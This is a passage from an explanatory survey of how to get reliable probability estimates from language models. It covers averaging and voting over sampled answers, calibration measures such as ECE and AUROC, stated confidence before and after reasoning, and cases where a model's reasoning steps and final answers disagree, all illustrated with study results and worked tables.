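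In this example, a model's probability estimates are 12 percentage points too high on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between samples is 0.6. The last column combines this bias and variation into a root mean square error.

| Estimates averaged | Standard deviation | Constant bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 12 | 15.6 |
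| 5 | 8.2 | 12 | 14.6 |
| 25 | 7.8 | 12 | 14.3 |
| No limit | 7.7 | 12 | 14.3 |

Five independent estimates would have reduced the standard deviation to 4.5, but the bias would still be 12 points and the total error 12.8. Anchoring is a likely source of such a bias. Every sample comes from the same prompt, so if the prompt contains a misleading number, averaging does not remove the shift it causes.

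The variance formula also shows that n estimates with correlation r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. In the example, five estimates are worth about 1.5. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this to votes in competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as "work backwards", did not help.

Sampling from different models may also add little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different models and concluded that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The formula above gives 1.2.

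### Tests on forecasts and decisions

Averaging usually improves forecasts by a modest amount. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the mean of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.142, compared with 0.152 for one forecast. The averages were also more coherent. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that the median of five forecasts generally beat a single one on 965 questions. The gains were small in *CHAIN* (2026), which averaged five DeepSeek-V3 forecasts on eight datasets. A method that works through the causes and timing of events did better with about the same number of model calls.

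*AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared several ways of combining ten forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model searches for evidence to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean, moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |

Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five forecasts. Having a model choose one of the forecasts was no better than choosing at random, but letting it look up more evidence helped. The largest gain came from multiplying the log-odds of the mean forecast by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. This helped because the forecasts were too close to 50%, which averaging alone does not correct. The adjustment would make an overconfident model's forecasts worse, so a user should test it on past questions first.

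Aitchison and colleagues tested every allowed combination of five models on 113 questions to find which worked best with five forecasts per question. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but replacing it lowered the score the most, because its forecasts differed more from the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, so it may not carry over exactly to new ones.

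Voting has done less well on decisions. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asked models which fruit a farmer should plant or which share an investor should buy. Self-consistency did poorly, especially when there were more options. The paper's alternative has the model list the unknowns that matter, such as the weather and prices, and estimate how likely each possibility is. The model then ranks possible outcomes by how well they meet the user's goal, and a program selects the option with the best expected result. This improved accuracy by up to 40% over the other methods. Voting may do worse because it counts only which option each chain preferred, not how much the user stands to gain or lose.

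### Agreement as a confidence signal

The samples can also indicate how far to trust the combined answer. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested this with 11 models on nine reasoning datasets, taking 40 samples per question. They compared three measures:

- Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer.
- The entropy measure is 1 − H / ln(k), where k is the number of different answers and H is the entropy, calculated as in the previous section.
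- First-second distance is the share for the most common answer minus the share for the runner-up.

The following table applies them to two sets of ten samples.

| Answers | Agreement | Entropy measure | First-second distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five A, four B, one C | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Five A, one each of B to F | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Agreement is the same in both cases, although A has a close rival only in the first.

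Lyu and colleagues treated each measure as the probability that the answer was right and calculated its Brier score. For GPT-4, the three measures scored between 0.114 and 0.119, better than the 0.154 and 0.181 from two methods that asked the model to state its confidence. Asking for written steps also improved calibration in the larger models. Taking 3 to 5 samples gave much more reliable estimates than taking one, and the gains levelled off at about 15 to 20. They tested sample size only with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a current model may need a different number.

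Agreement between samples is less useful on questions that are too hard for the model. On the questions with the highest agreement in Bahuguna's test, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tried voting only when early samples disagreed, but this did not improve on always voting. Samples may also agree for reasons unrelated to content. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions reduced the accuracy of the vote from 50% to 29%. A user who samples answers to multiple-choice questions should change the order of the options each time.

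Agreement between chains doesn't measure the probability of an event. If five chains all give a 70% chance of rain, they agree completely, but the forecast is still 70%.

### Asking for five estimates in one reply

A method that takes less compute is to ask for several estimates in one prompt. An-Sheng Jhang tested this method in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026). The prompt asks for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model rates it, and a program calculates the weighted mean.

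One question describes Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and asks how likely he is to drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is 1.925%. When asked for one estimate in a separate conversation, the model gave 2%.

The model writes each of these five numbers with the earlier ones in its context, so they are not independent samples. Here it produced a neat range from low to high. A mistake in reading the question would affect the whole list. In self-consistency, each chain starts from the original prompt, and the model cannot see the other answers.

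Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. The study tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 8B without reasoning, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort. The main experiments used 50 anchoring questions, 90 hindsight questions, 20 base-rate scenarios, 35 conjunction items, and 32 choices involving a default or an existing arrangement.

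The base-rate scenarios gave all the numbers in a structured form, and half of them used the 90% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate of the disease problem. In a preliminary test, all 48 single answers from every model were within one percentage point of the correct posterior. This left almost no error for multiple estimates to reduce, so Jhang reported the base-rate results without a formal test. Asking for five weighted estimates raised the average error by 1.0 point for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 points for Qwen3, and made little difference for the other models. The single-answer prompt let the model write out its working first, so the accuracy of the single answers does not show that these models can do the calculation without steps.

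Jhang also measured how far each model's probability for a conjunction exceeded its probability for the less likely of the two parts, an excess that should never be above zero. On 20 character sketches, with each question in its own conversation, the excess averaged 13.0 points for Qwen3 and 9.6 for gpt-oss-120b, and was close to zero or negative for the other models. Asking about the parts and the conjunction together lowered the excess by 2.3 to 3.4 points in the four models with a formal test. Using five estimates had no confirmed effect.

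Across all the experiments, 11 of the 45 planned tests confirmed an effect, and only one effect was reliably larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance. In that case, asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates increased its error by 10.7 points. The task gave the model information that an event had happened, so the correct probability was 100%. On the same task, the error of Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell by 4.2 points.

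### Why the form of the request matters

Jhang then ran a follow-up with base-rate problems written as stories. GPT-4o mini was off by an average of 10.9 percentage points when it gave one estimate and 19.3 when it gave five in any order. An explicit updating procedure, which focused the model on the posterior, reduced the error to 6.4. Each figure comes from only four problems.

The improvement did not hold up in a larger experiment with eight story problems on five response scales. The procedure there had the model write down the prior, the shift due to the evidence and the final estimate, and it raised the error of three of the five models. GPT-4o mini's error, for example, rose from 15.7 points to 25.4. Some of the scales were unusual, such as 0 to 13, which may have made the arithmetic harder.

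A further preregistered experiment gives clearer evidence. Four models without built-in reasoning answered 12 base-rate scenarios and 8 pairs of framing problems. In the framing problems, the models had to combine two groups' success rates, which the prompt gave either directly or as failure rates. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Request | Base-rate problems | Framing problems |
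|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Using five weighted estimates improved results on framing but worsened them on base rates. The improvement on framing came largely from one model, Gemma 4 26B. Ordinary arithmetic steps gave the best results on both.

Asking the models for weights raised the base-rate error by 2.75 points, but when Jhang ignored the weights on the same five numbers, the error changed by only 0.05, so the request must have changed which numbers the models wrote. A user who wants the benefit of averaging should therefore send the question several times instead of asking for a list.

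### Choosing between one answer, a vote and an average

A vote counts only the final answers, not the steps that led to them. If five chains leave out the false positives in the disease problem and all conclude that the patient's chance of being ill is "less than half", the unanimous answer is correct but the method is wrong. Voting can remove an isolated slip, such as writing 83.3% after calculating 0.0833. But agreement between answers doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, so somebody still has to read at least one of the winning chains.

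For a problem with a formula, one answer with written steps is usually enough if the user checks the calculation or has a program run it. If checking is impractical, three to five samples will show whether the result is stable, and the median is safer than the mean.

When the options are fixed, a vote across sampled answers is worth using if the model is right more often than not on similar questions with known answers. If the model usually picks the same wrong option, more votes will make the result worse, and the money is better spent on a stronger model or more evidence.

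For a forecast or another estimate without a formula, it helps to take the mean or median of about five separate answers, including answers from a different model if its accuracy is similar. If the answers fall into two distant groups, such as three near 20% and two near 80%, the chains are probably based on different interpretations of the question or different facts. It is then better to find and resolve the disagreement before averaging.

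## Asking for a confidence figure after reasoning

After a model answers a question, the user can ask how likely the answer is to be right. The model must then make a second judgement under uncertainty, about its own work. If that judgement is good, the user can use it to decide which answers to check.

In probability problems, the answer and the confidence figure are easy to mix up because both are probabilities. If a model answers 8.33% to the disease problem and adds that it is 95% confident, 8.33% is the patient's chance of being ill and 95% is the model's estimate of the chance that its calculation is right. A forecast needs only one figure, because a single outcome cannot show whether the forecast was right. Most studies of stated confidence therefore use questions with definite answers.

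### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

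ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. The table works through ten invented answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.175 + 0.025 + 0.010 = 0.21. The model's average confidence is 81% and it got 60% of the answers right, so the overall gap is also 21 points. The two match because the model is overconfident in every bin. If both of the 55% answers had been right, the overall gap would shrink to 11 points but the ECE would rise to 0.29. Underconfidence in one bin offsets overconfidence in another when calculating the overall gap but not the ECE, so the ECE is never smaller than the overall gap.

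A low ECE does not make the figures useful. A model that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% would have an ECE of zero, but its figures would not help anyone find the mistakes. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers above score 0.52. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a model with an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508, which probably gave nearly the same figure every time.

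### Confidence before and after the answer

A user can ask a model for its confidence before or after it answers a question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt for each case. In the first, the model is given a question and estimates its chance of solving it, without being allowed to try. In the second, the model is given the question with its own answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

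Finlay and colleagues point out that asking for confidence before reasoning and asking for it afterwards elicit different probabilities. Confidence stated before reasoning is P(right | question), the chance that the model will answer the question correctly. Confidence stated afterwards is P(right | question, reasoning, answer), the chance that the particular answer it gave is correct. If a model solves the disease problem in seven attempts out of ten, its confidence should be 70% before an attempt but close to zero after one that ended in the wrong answer, 83.3%.

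They trained two models to state their confidence before reasoning and again afterwards. Training rewarded the first figure for matching the share of right answers across 32 attempts at the question, and the second for matching whether the answer just given was right. On mathematics problems, the larger model's average confidence before reasoning was 93.6% for questions it later got right and 91.2% for those it got wrong. After reasoning, the averages were 86.8% and 64.6%, so the gap grew from about 2 percentage points to about 22.

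In one problem, 196 people have caught flu after two rounds of infection, and the question is how many people each patient infects per round. The smaller model was 80% confident at first. It then set up the equation 1 + x + x² = 196 instead of the correct (1 + x)² = 196, which gives 13. It found that its equation had no whole-number solution and answered 14 anyway, but lowered its confidence to 30%. This evidence of a mistake became available only when the model worked through the problem.

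Models without this special training improve less. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after answering. On mathematics, their average ECE fell from 0.29 before answering to 0.21 afterwards, and the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Gains on factual questions were smaller, and on logic questions the AUROC was higher before answering. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, about the same as for the ten invented answers.

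### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and, for each answer, chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count may be slightly off, because the published tables give identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on every set, which looks like a copying error.

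Higher accuracy does not explain the improvement in calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model got 71.8% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built from the same base model, got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.042. The ordinary model chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of the questions, while the reasoning model used more of the scale.

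Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning mattered by having GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning model's chains of thought. They then asked the reasoning model for its answer and confidence again, based on the edited text. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Chain of thought | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage on its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
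| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and corrections | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and corrections from the chain barely changed accuracy but made the ECE slightly worse than with no chain. Because an edited chain is one-sided, this mainly shows that the model's confidence depends on the doubts written in its chain. Telling the model to reflect on its confidence mattered much less than having it explore the question. Adding "Wait" to the end of the chain to force further reasoning did not consistently improve calibration.

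Ordinary models can benefit too. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 when the prompt included three examples of exploratory reasoning.

### Evidence that reasoning causes overconfidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and asked models to guess them. They repeated the test with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's ratings of the strength of the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

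Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the climate labels correctly with no reasoning, 45.0% at its best setting of up to 192 tokens, 35.7% at 768 tokens and 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, a three-point difference could easily be chance, but the drop to 35.7% is harder to attribute to chance. As the reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overstatement of the experts' average confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. On the cancer ratings, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

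Web search helped far more than any amount of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% of the climate labels correctly without search and 89.3% with it. However, the IPCC prints each label directly after the statement, so the model could have looked up the answer. The result is good evidence for looking up a published assessment, but weaker evidence that search improves a model's judgement when no such assessment exists.

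*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also reports overconfidence. Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 questions that each had a tempting wrong answer, such as the chance of drawing two red balls in a row from a box with two red and two blue. The correct answer is 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6, but many people say 1/4. They used four prompts to vary the amount of reasoning requested.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
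|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The paper concludes that calibration was worst with light reasoning, but the last two columns cannot both be right for the same answers, because the ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Judged by that gap, overconfidence was greatest without reasoning, and heavy reasoning halved it. Average confidence stayed between 95% and 99% at every level of reasoning, so nearly all of the improvement came from better answers. The data are also limited, because only 42% of all responses, including some from a larger model, contained a usable answer and confidence figure, and a model may be less likely to give a number when it is unsure.

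### Facts, difficulty and the length of the chain

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that the effect depends on the type of question. They compared ordinary models, models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and models given further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. On competition mathematics, three 32-billion-parameter models, one of each type, had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.752, 0.240 and 0.183 respectively. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, their ECEs were 0.623, 0.702 and 0.624, so the reasoning models did no better than the ordinary one. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its ordinary counterpart on both.

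The smaller reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. On two sets of factual questions, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined 2,492 times, and the two reasoning models only 76 and 63 times. When the reasoning models attempted questions that the ordinary model declined, they were right less than 4% of the time.

On science questions, longer chains of thought were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) showed no clear trend up to 10,000 tokens and rose modestly beyond that for the smaller models. Reasoning length was not fixed, and the models probably wrote more on harder questions, so these results do not show that the extra length caused the errors.

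### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What varied | What the confidence was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Ordinary or reasoning model | The model's own answer | Better in 33 of 36 comparisons |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Token budget of one model | Experts' confidence in a statement | More overstatement with a few hundred tokens |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Amount of reasoning requested from one small model | The model's own answer | Smaller gap, contradictory ECE |
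| Zeng and colleagues | Type of training | The model's own answer | Better on reasoning, worse or no better on facts in small models |

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. If the IPCC has medium confidence in a statement and a model guesses "high", the model has overstated the experts' certainty. The model might still have reported low confidence in its guess, but Lacombe and colleagues did not ask for that figure. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is less confident in its answers when they are wrong.

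The studies also changed different things. Training a model to reason changes how it explores a question, while a larger token budget only lets the same model write more. Reasoning models can therefore be better calibrated than ordinary ones even if extra tokens don't help, which is consistent with the finding that adding "Wait" didn't help. Kraishan's tests of reasoning budgets and bias also found no reliable benefit from more tokens.

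Difficulty explains another part. Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. both compared R1-Distill-Qwen with the ordinary Qwen2.5 model. The reasoning model was better calibrated on TriviaQA, where it got 73% right, and worse calibrated on SimpleQA, where it got 7% right. It rarely stated a confidence below 55% on TriviaQA. If it never went below 55% on SimpleQA, its ECE there would be at least 0.48.

The effect of reasoning also depends on where the confidence figure comes from. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made the probability a model assigned to its answer a worse guide to accuracy, likely because the written chain makes the final answer almost certain, even if the chain is wrong. But agreement among sampled answers became better calibrated with reasoning in all 16 comparisons.

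These differences do not explain why Gemini's guesses became more overconfident within a few hundred tokens, or why its accuracy recovered at much larger budgets. Only one model went through that test. It is also unclear why models respond differently to the same request. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that having reasoning models critically examine their own chains of thought improved calibration overall but made Claude more overconfident. Overconfidence has also persisted beyond the models in these studies. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) reduced it on 16 benchmarks with extra training based on the model's own repeated attempts.

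### Asking the model to think again

Some users test an answer by asking the model to reconsider. This was often harmful with 2024 models. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 to judge whether each of 250 arguments was valid, and then prompted them with "Please think again carefully".

GPT-4 Turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers but also 83% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell from 66% to 45%, which is worse than guessing. Mistral changed nearly all of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 33%. GPT-4o changed 18% of its answers, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 66%. On 46 puzzles about probability and statistics, GPT-4 Turbo's and Mistral's second answers were again worse than their first, but GPT-4o's were not.

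GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was 100% for all its judgements about the arguments, including those it abandoned when asked to think again.

The wording of the request had a large effect. On a separate set of questions about cause and effect, Mistral kept 13% of its answers after the plain request, but 98% when it had just stated its confidence and the request explained that double-checking was routine. The plain request probably implied that the answer was wrong.

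This makes the method misleading for someone who already knows the answer. A teacher who challenges GPT-4 Turbo only when it is wrong will see it correct 98% of its mistakes, and will never see it abandon a right answer. For someone who does not know the answer, it is some evidence that an answer is right if the model keeps it when challenged, since the few answers that GPT-4 Turbo kept were right 93% of the time. If the model changes its answer, the first answer was unstable, but that is no reason to prefer the new one. Current models may behave differently, so it is worth testing the method on a few questions with known answers, including some the model got right.

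### Reading a confidence figure

A model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stick with its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answers again and decided whether to pass each one to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was a weak predictor of correctness, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. It was a better predictor of whether the model passed the answer on, with an AUROC typically about 0.20 higher. Four reasoning models also showed this pattern.

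Higher stated confidence can still indicate that an answer is more likely to be right. On Pawitan and Holmes's questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 95%, and 60% of the time when it was lower. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy barely differed, at 72% and 71%. Users therefore need to test whether a particular model's confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones before using them to decide which answers to check.

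To correct a model's stated confidence, a user can collect questions with known answers, similar to the ones that matter, and record how often the model is right at each level of confidence. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 60% of the time, as in the invented example, the user can read "95%" as 60%. Five answers are too few for this, since the standard error would be 22 percentage points, but with 100 answers at that level it would be about 5. The correction applies only to similar questions, as the contrast between TriviaQA and SimpleQA shows, and it may stop working after a model update.

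It is better to ask for the confidence figure after the answer than before it. The model may also be less biased if the answer appears to come from someone else. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested this by presenting the same answer as either the model's own or the user's. A user can do something similar by pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be correct.

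A confidence figure also doesn't show where a mistake might be. If a model answers 9.1% to the disease problem and gives its confidence as 90%, the user can't tell from that figure which number it misread, but redoing the calculation would show this.

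## Right steps with a wrong answer, and wrong steps with a right one

A user has to read the steps to find a mistake in an answer, which works only if the answer follows from them. In tests of models from 2023, many right answers came after faulty reasoning, and some wrong answers came after sound reasoning. Stronger models seem to make fewer errors in their steps, but there appear to be no published counts of either mismatch for current models on probability problems.

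### Twelve puzzles and seven models

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models twelve puzzles, ten times each, for 120 responses per model. Nine were classic puzzles from psychology, and three were versions psychologists reworded to make them easier for people. The set included the Linda problem, the Monty Hall problem and a logic puzzle about turning over cards. In the puzzle about AIDS, which is the closest to the disease problem, solvers can easily confuse a conditional probability with its inverse.

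Reasoning counted as sound if it followed the rules of logic and probability. A miscalculation or a false statement made it faulty, even if the answer was right. The table gives the results as percentages of each model's responses.

| Model | Right answer, sound reasoning | Right answer, faulty reasoning | Wrong answer, sound reasoning | Wrong answer, faulty reasoning | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
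| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 11.7 | 0.8 | 18.3 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 55.0 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 0.8 |
| Bard | 35.8 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 27.5 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 62.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70b | 15.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 13b | 5.0 | 19.2 | 0 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 7b | 2.5 | 19.2 | 0 | 77.5 | 0.8 |

GPT-4 gave a right answer after faulty reasoning in 11.7% of its responses, and a wrong answer after sound reasoning in 0.8% (one response). Bard's rates were 23.3% and 13.3%.

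The reasoning was faulty in 14% of GPT-4's right answers and 39% of Bard's. For Llama 2 7b it was faulty in 88%, or 23 of 26, so a right answer from that model was almost no evidence of sound reasoning. Many of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since puzzles such as Monty Hall have only a few possible answers. Bard's right answers more often had faulty reasoning when the puzzle required calculation. On those puzzles, 39% of all its responses were right with faulty reasoning and only 20% were right with sound reasoning.

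Bard showed the opposite mismatch, correct reasoning with a wrong answer, on a reworded card-selection puzzle. The solver sees one side of each of four letters and must choose which to turn over to check that every letter to the USA has a 90-cent stamp. Letter 1 has a 90-cent stamp, letter 2 is going to Italy, letter 3 has a 50-cent stamp and letter 4 is going to the USA. The right choice is letters 3 and 4, because letter 3 might be going to the USA and letter 4 might not have a 90-cent stamp. Bard explained both points correctly and wrote that both letters needed turning over. But it had opened with "The answer is d) Letter 4", and it ended with letter 4 alone. It may have repeated the choice it made before writing any reasoning.

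The percentages are less precise than they look, because ten responses to the same puzzle are not independent evidence. Bard's 16 wrong answers with sound reasoning could have come from as few as two puzzles. All seven models are also obsolete, so these rates are not a reliable guide to current models.

### Counts from newer models

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight newer models on probability problems, each with reasoning on and off. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises but only 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive set, at 84%. The researchers marked only final answers, so a right answer reached through faulty working earned full marks, and some of the wrong answers may have followed sound working.

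The nearest recent counts come from other subjects, including mathematics, where papers such as *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) call a right answer with faulty steps a "false positive". This is unrelated to a false positive on a medical test. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people check the work of leading models, and the checkers found faults behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27. These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers picked questions on which a small model's right answers had all had faulty steps. Some of the faults were gaps in a proof, such as failing to consider a zero denominator, rather than wrong numbers.

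Mismatches between steps and answers are also more common on harder problems. In 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* estimated that 8% of a model's right answers to competition problems had faulty reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that a model's steps and answers disagreed more often on arithmetic problems harder than those it had trained on.

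In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested models on 300 questions that require combining two facts from a passage, and marked their answers to two sub-questions as well as the final answer. OpenAI's o1-preview got both sub-questions right but the final answer wrong on 9.8% of the questions. On 8.9%, it got the final answer right despite getting at least one sub-question wrong. GPT-4's rates were 12.3% and 8.0%. Some of these mismatches may not be real, because the marking required an exact match, so "Messi" was marked wrong if the key said "Lionel Messi".

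Reasoning models can also abandon a right answer they have already found. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, gave 28 reasoning models questions that small ordinary models could answer reliably. In one case, a model reached the right answer early but dropped it after excessive checking. DeepSeek-R1 made almost no errors in its reasoning, while weaker models, such as a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, often made errors on the way to a right answer.

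### Decoding a cipher letter by letter

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the task of decoding a shift cipher, in which a program can check every step. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The prompt gave the model one solved example and had it decode a seven-letter word one letter per line, then write out the whole word, which should be the decoded letters joined together.

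Suppose a model decodes four letters as S, T, A and Z. Those letters spell STAZ, but the model may answer STAY because that word is far more common in the text models learn from. The answer is then wrong if the model decoded the letters correctly, but right if the hidden word was STAY and the model had misread the last letter.

Each row of the table shows how often GPT-4's steps and answers agreed for 100 words. The common words included "mariner" and "shrines", and the rare ones included nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw".

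| Hidden word | Shift | Right steps, right answer | Right steps, wrong answer | Faulty steps, right answer | Faulty steps, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Common | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rare | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rare | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With a shift of 4, faulty steps still ended in the right answer for 34 of 74 common words, but only 1 of 79 rare ones. Correct steps ended in a wrong answer for 7 of 26 common words and 14 of 21 rare ones. In both cases, the answer moved towards a more likely word.

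This pull helped GPT-4 with common words and hurt it with rare ones. At a shift of 4, it got 53 common words and 8 rare ones right. If it had joined the letters it had decoded, it would have got 26 common words and 21 rare ones right. Prabhakar and colleagues report that, across all shifts, joining the letters would generally have been more accurate.

People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, so GPT-4 had probably seen many examples of it. GPT-4 recovered from faulty steps more often at this shift, even when the word was rare. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it could reach the answer either by using the letters it had written or by going straight from the coded word to a decoded word it had memorized.

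A model might also correct a mistake without writing the correction down. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models could give right answers after researchers had corrupted their reasoning, even with the original question removed.

### From letters to probabilities

The cipher results come from a single letter-decoding task, and the table covers one old model. They show that correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer, even when the model only has to copy the results of those steps. A model generates its final answer the same way it generates the rest of its text, so what it learned in training can still influence that answer. This should apply to probability problems too, although the size of the effect may be very different.

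Some evidence suggests that remembered answers interfere with probability judgements. In the usual Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host opens another door without the car. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In Avena and colleagues' version, two doors hide sheep, and the player wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two, and the player sees that it is not the sheep they want.

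The player is equally likely to have first chosen the special sheep, the ordinary sheep or the car. The host then revealed the ordinary sheep, so the player cannot have chosen it. The host had to reveal it if the player chose the special sheep, but would reveal it only half the time if the player chose the car. The weights are 1/3 for the special sheep and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for the car, so the player's door hides the special sheep with a probability of 2/3, and the player should not switch. Several models answered "switch", which is the solution to the famous version. The study doesn't classify the models' steps, so it isn't clear whether any of them reasoned correctly before giving that answer.

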